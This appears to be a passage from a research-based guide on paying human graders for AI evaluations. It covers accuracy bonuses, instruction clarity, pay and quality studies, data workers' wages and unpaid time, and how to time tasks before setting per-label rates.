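In further tests with four tasks, Ho and colleagues found that bonuses helped only where people who spent longer did better work. An evaluator can check for this pattern in a pilot before paying bonuses, though graders who take longer may just be more capable.

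Clear instructions may be a better use of money than accuracy bonuses. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) assigned 307 image labellers to groups with different instructions and pay. Accuracy was 14 per cent higher with specific rules than with vague standards, but only 3 per cent higher with a £3 accuracy bonus on top of £4.50 base pay. The group given both specific rules and the bonus was the most accurate, but took 32 per cent longer per image than the fastest group.

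A bonus can also reward the wrong behaviour. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people could accept an AI's recommendation or earn a bonus by solving the task themselves. Across two bonus schemes, reliance on the AI fell from 22 per cent to between 13 and 15 per cent on tasks where people did better than the AI. On tasks where the AI did better, reliance fell further, from 73 per cent to between 30 and 52 per cent. Some participants collected the bonus by choosing to solve the task themselves and then submitting the AI's answer. An evaluator who pays graders extra for working without AI would face the same problem.

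Higher pay increases the amount of work people do more reliably than it improves the quality. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Mason and Watts in which better-paid workers completed more tasks but did not do them any better. *Finish Them!* (Gao and Parameswaran, 2014) uses pay to meet deadlines. Its method raises the price when workers are taking tasks too slowly and lowers it when work is ahead of schedule. This cut costs by up to 30 per cent compared with an earlier pricing scheme.

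Other studies conflict on whether higher pay improves quality. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) cites some in which quality rose with pay, one in which it rose and then fell, and several in which it stayed the same. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), a worker said that very high rates make people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them, which might explain a fall. Workers in the same survey said bonuses made them try harder, but they worried that clients might not pay the bonuses.

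### Wages and working conditions

US data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer. These figures are self-reported, and AWU-CWA is a union with an interest in the findings.

Hourly rates overstate what many of these workers earn for their time. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they got paid when no tasks were available. A worker with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns about $11.80 per hour at the computer. Mechanical Turk workers surveyed in 2023 gave $13.72, on average, as the lowest rate they would accept.

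Training can also be unpaid. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli says that workers mostly have to train themselves in their own time and at their own expense. The article cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, with about a third of those hours unpaid. TIME reported on a separate study of 250 workers on the five platforms that AI companies used most to find gig workers. Counting unpaid time, these workers earned an average of $2.15 an hour. In *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, Rojas describes a movement for better wages and conditions that stretches from Kenya to Colombia.

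These conditions can affect the labels as well as the workers. In the US survey, 87 per cent said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also list sudden loss of access to work among the reasons workers struggle to make ends meet. A grader who could lose her income for disagreeing with the majority has the same reason to hide her judgement as one who is paid for agreeing with the majority. An evaluator can reduce that pressure by telling graders they will not lose work just for disagreeing, and by checking unusual labels before removing anyone.

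An evaluator who pays by the label should time the work before setting the rate. *A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026) set a rate of $0.50 per example after its co-authors had graded for six hours themselves, so that graders would earn at least the minimum wage. People who designed a task will probably do it faster than newcomers, so it would be safer to time a few new graders, including the time they take to read the instructions. At $0.50 per output, a grader who takes two minutes on each earns $15 an hour, and one who takes four minutes earns $7.50.
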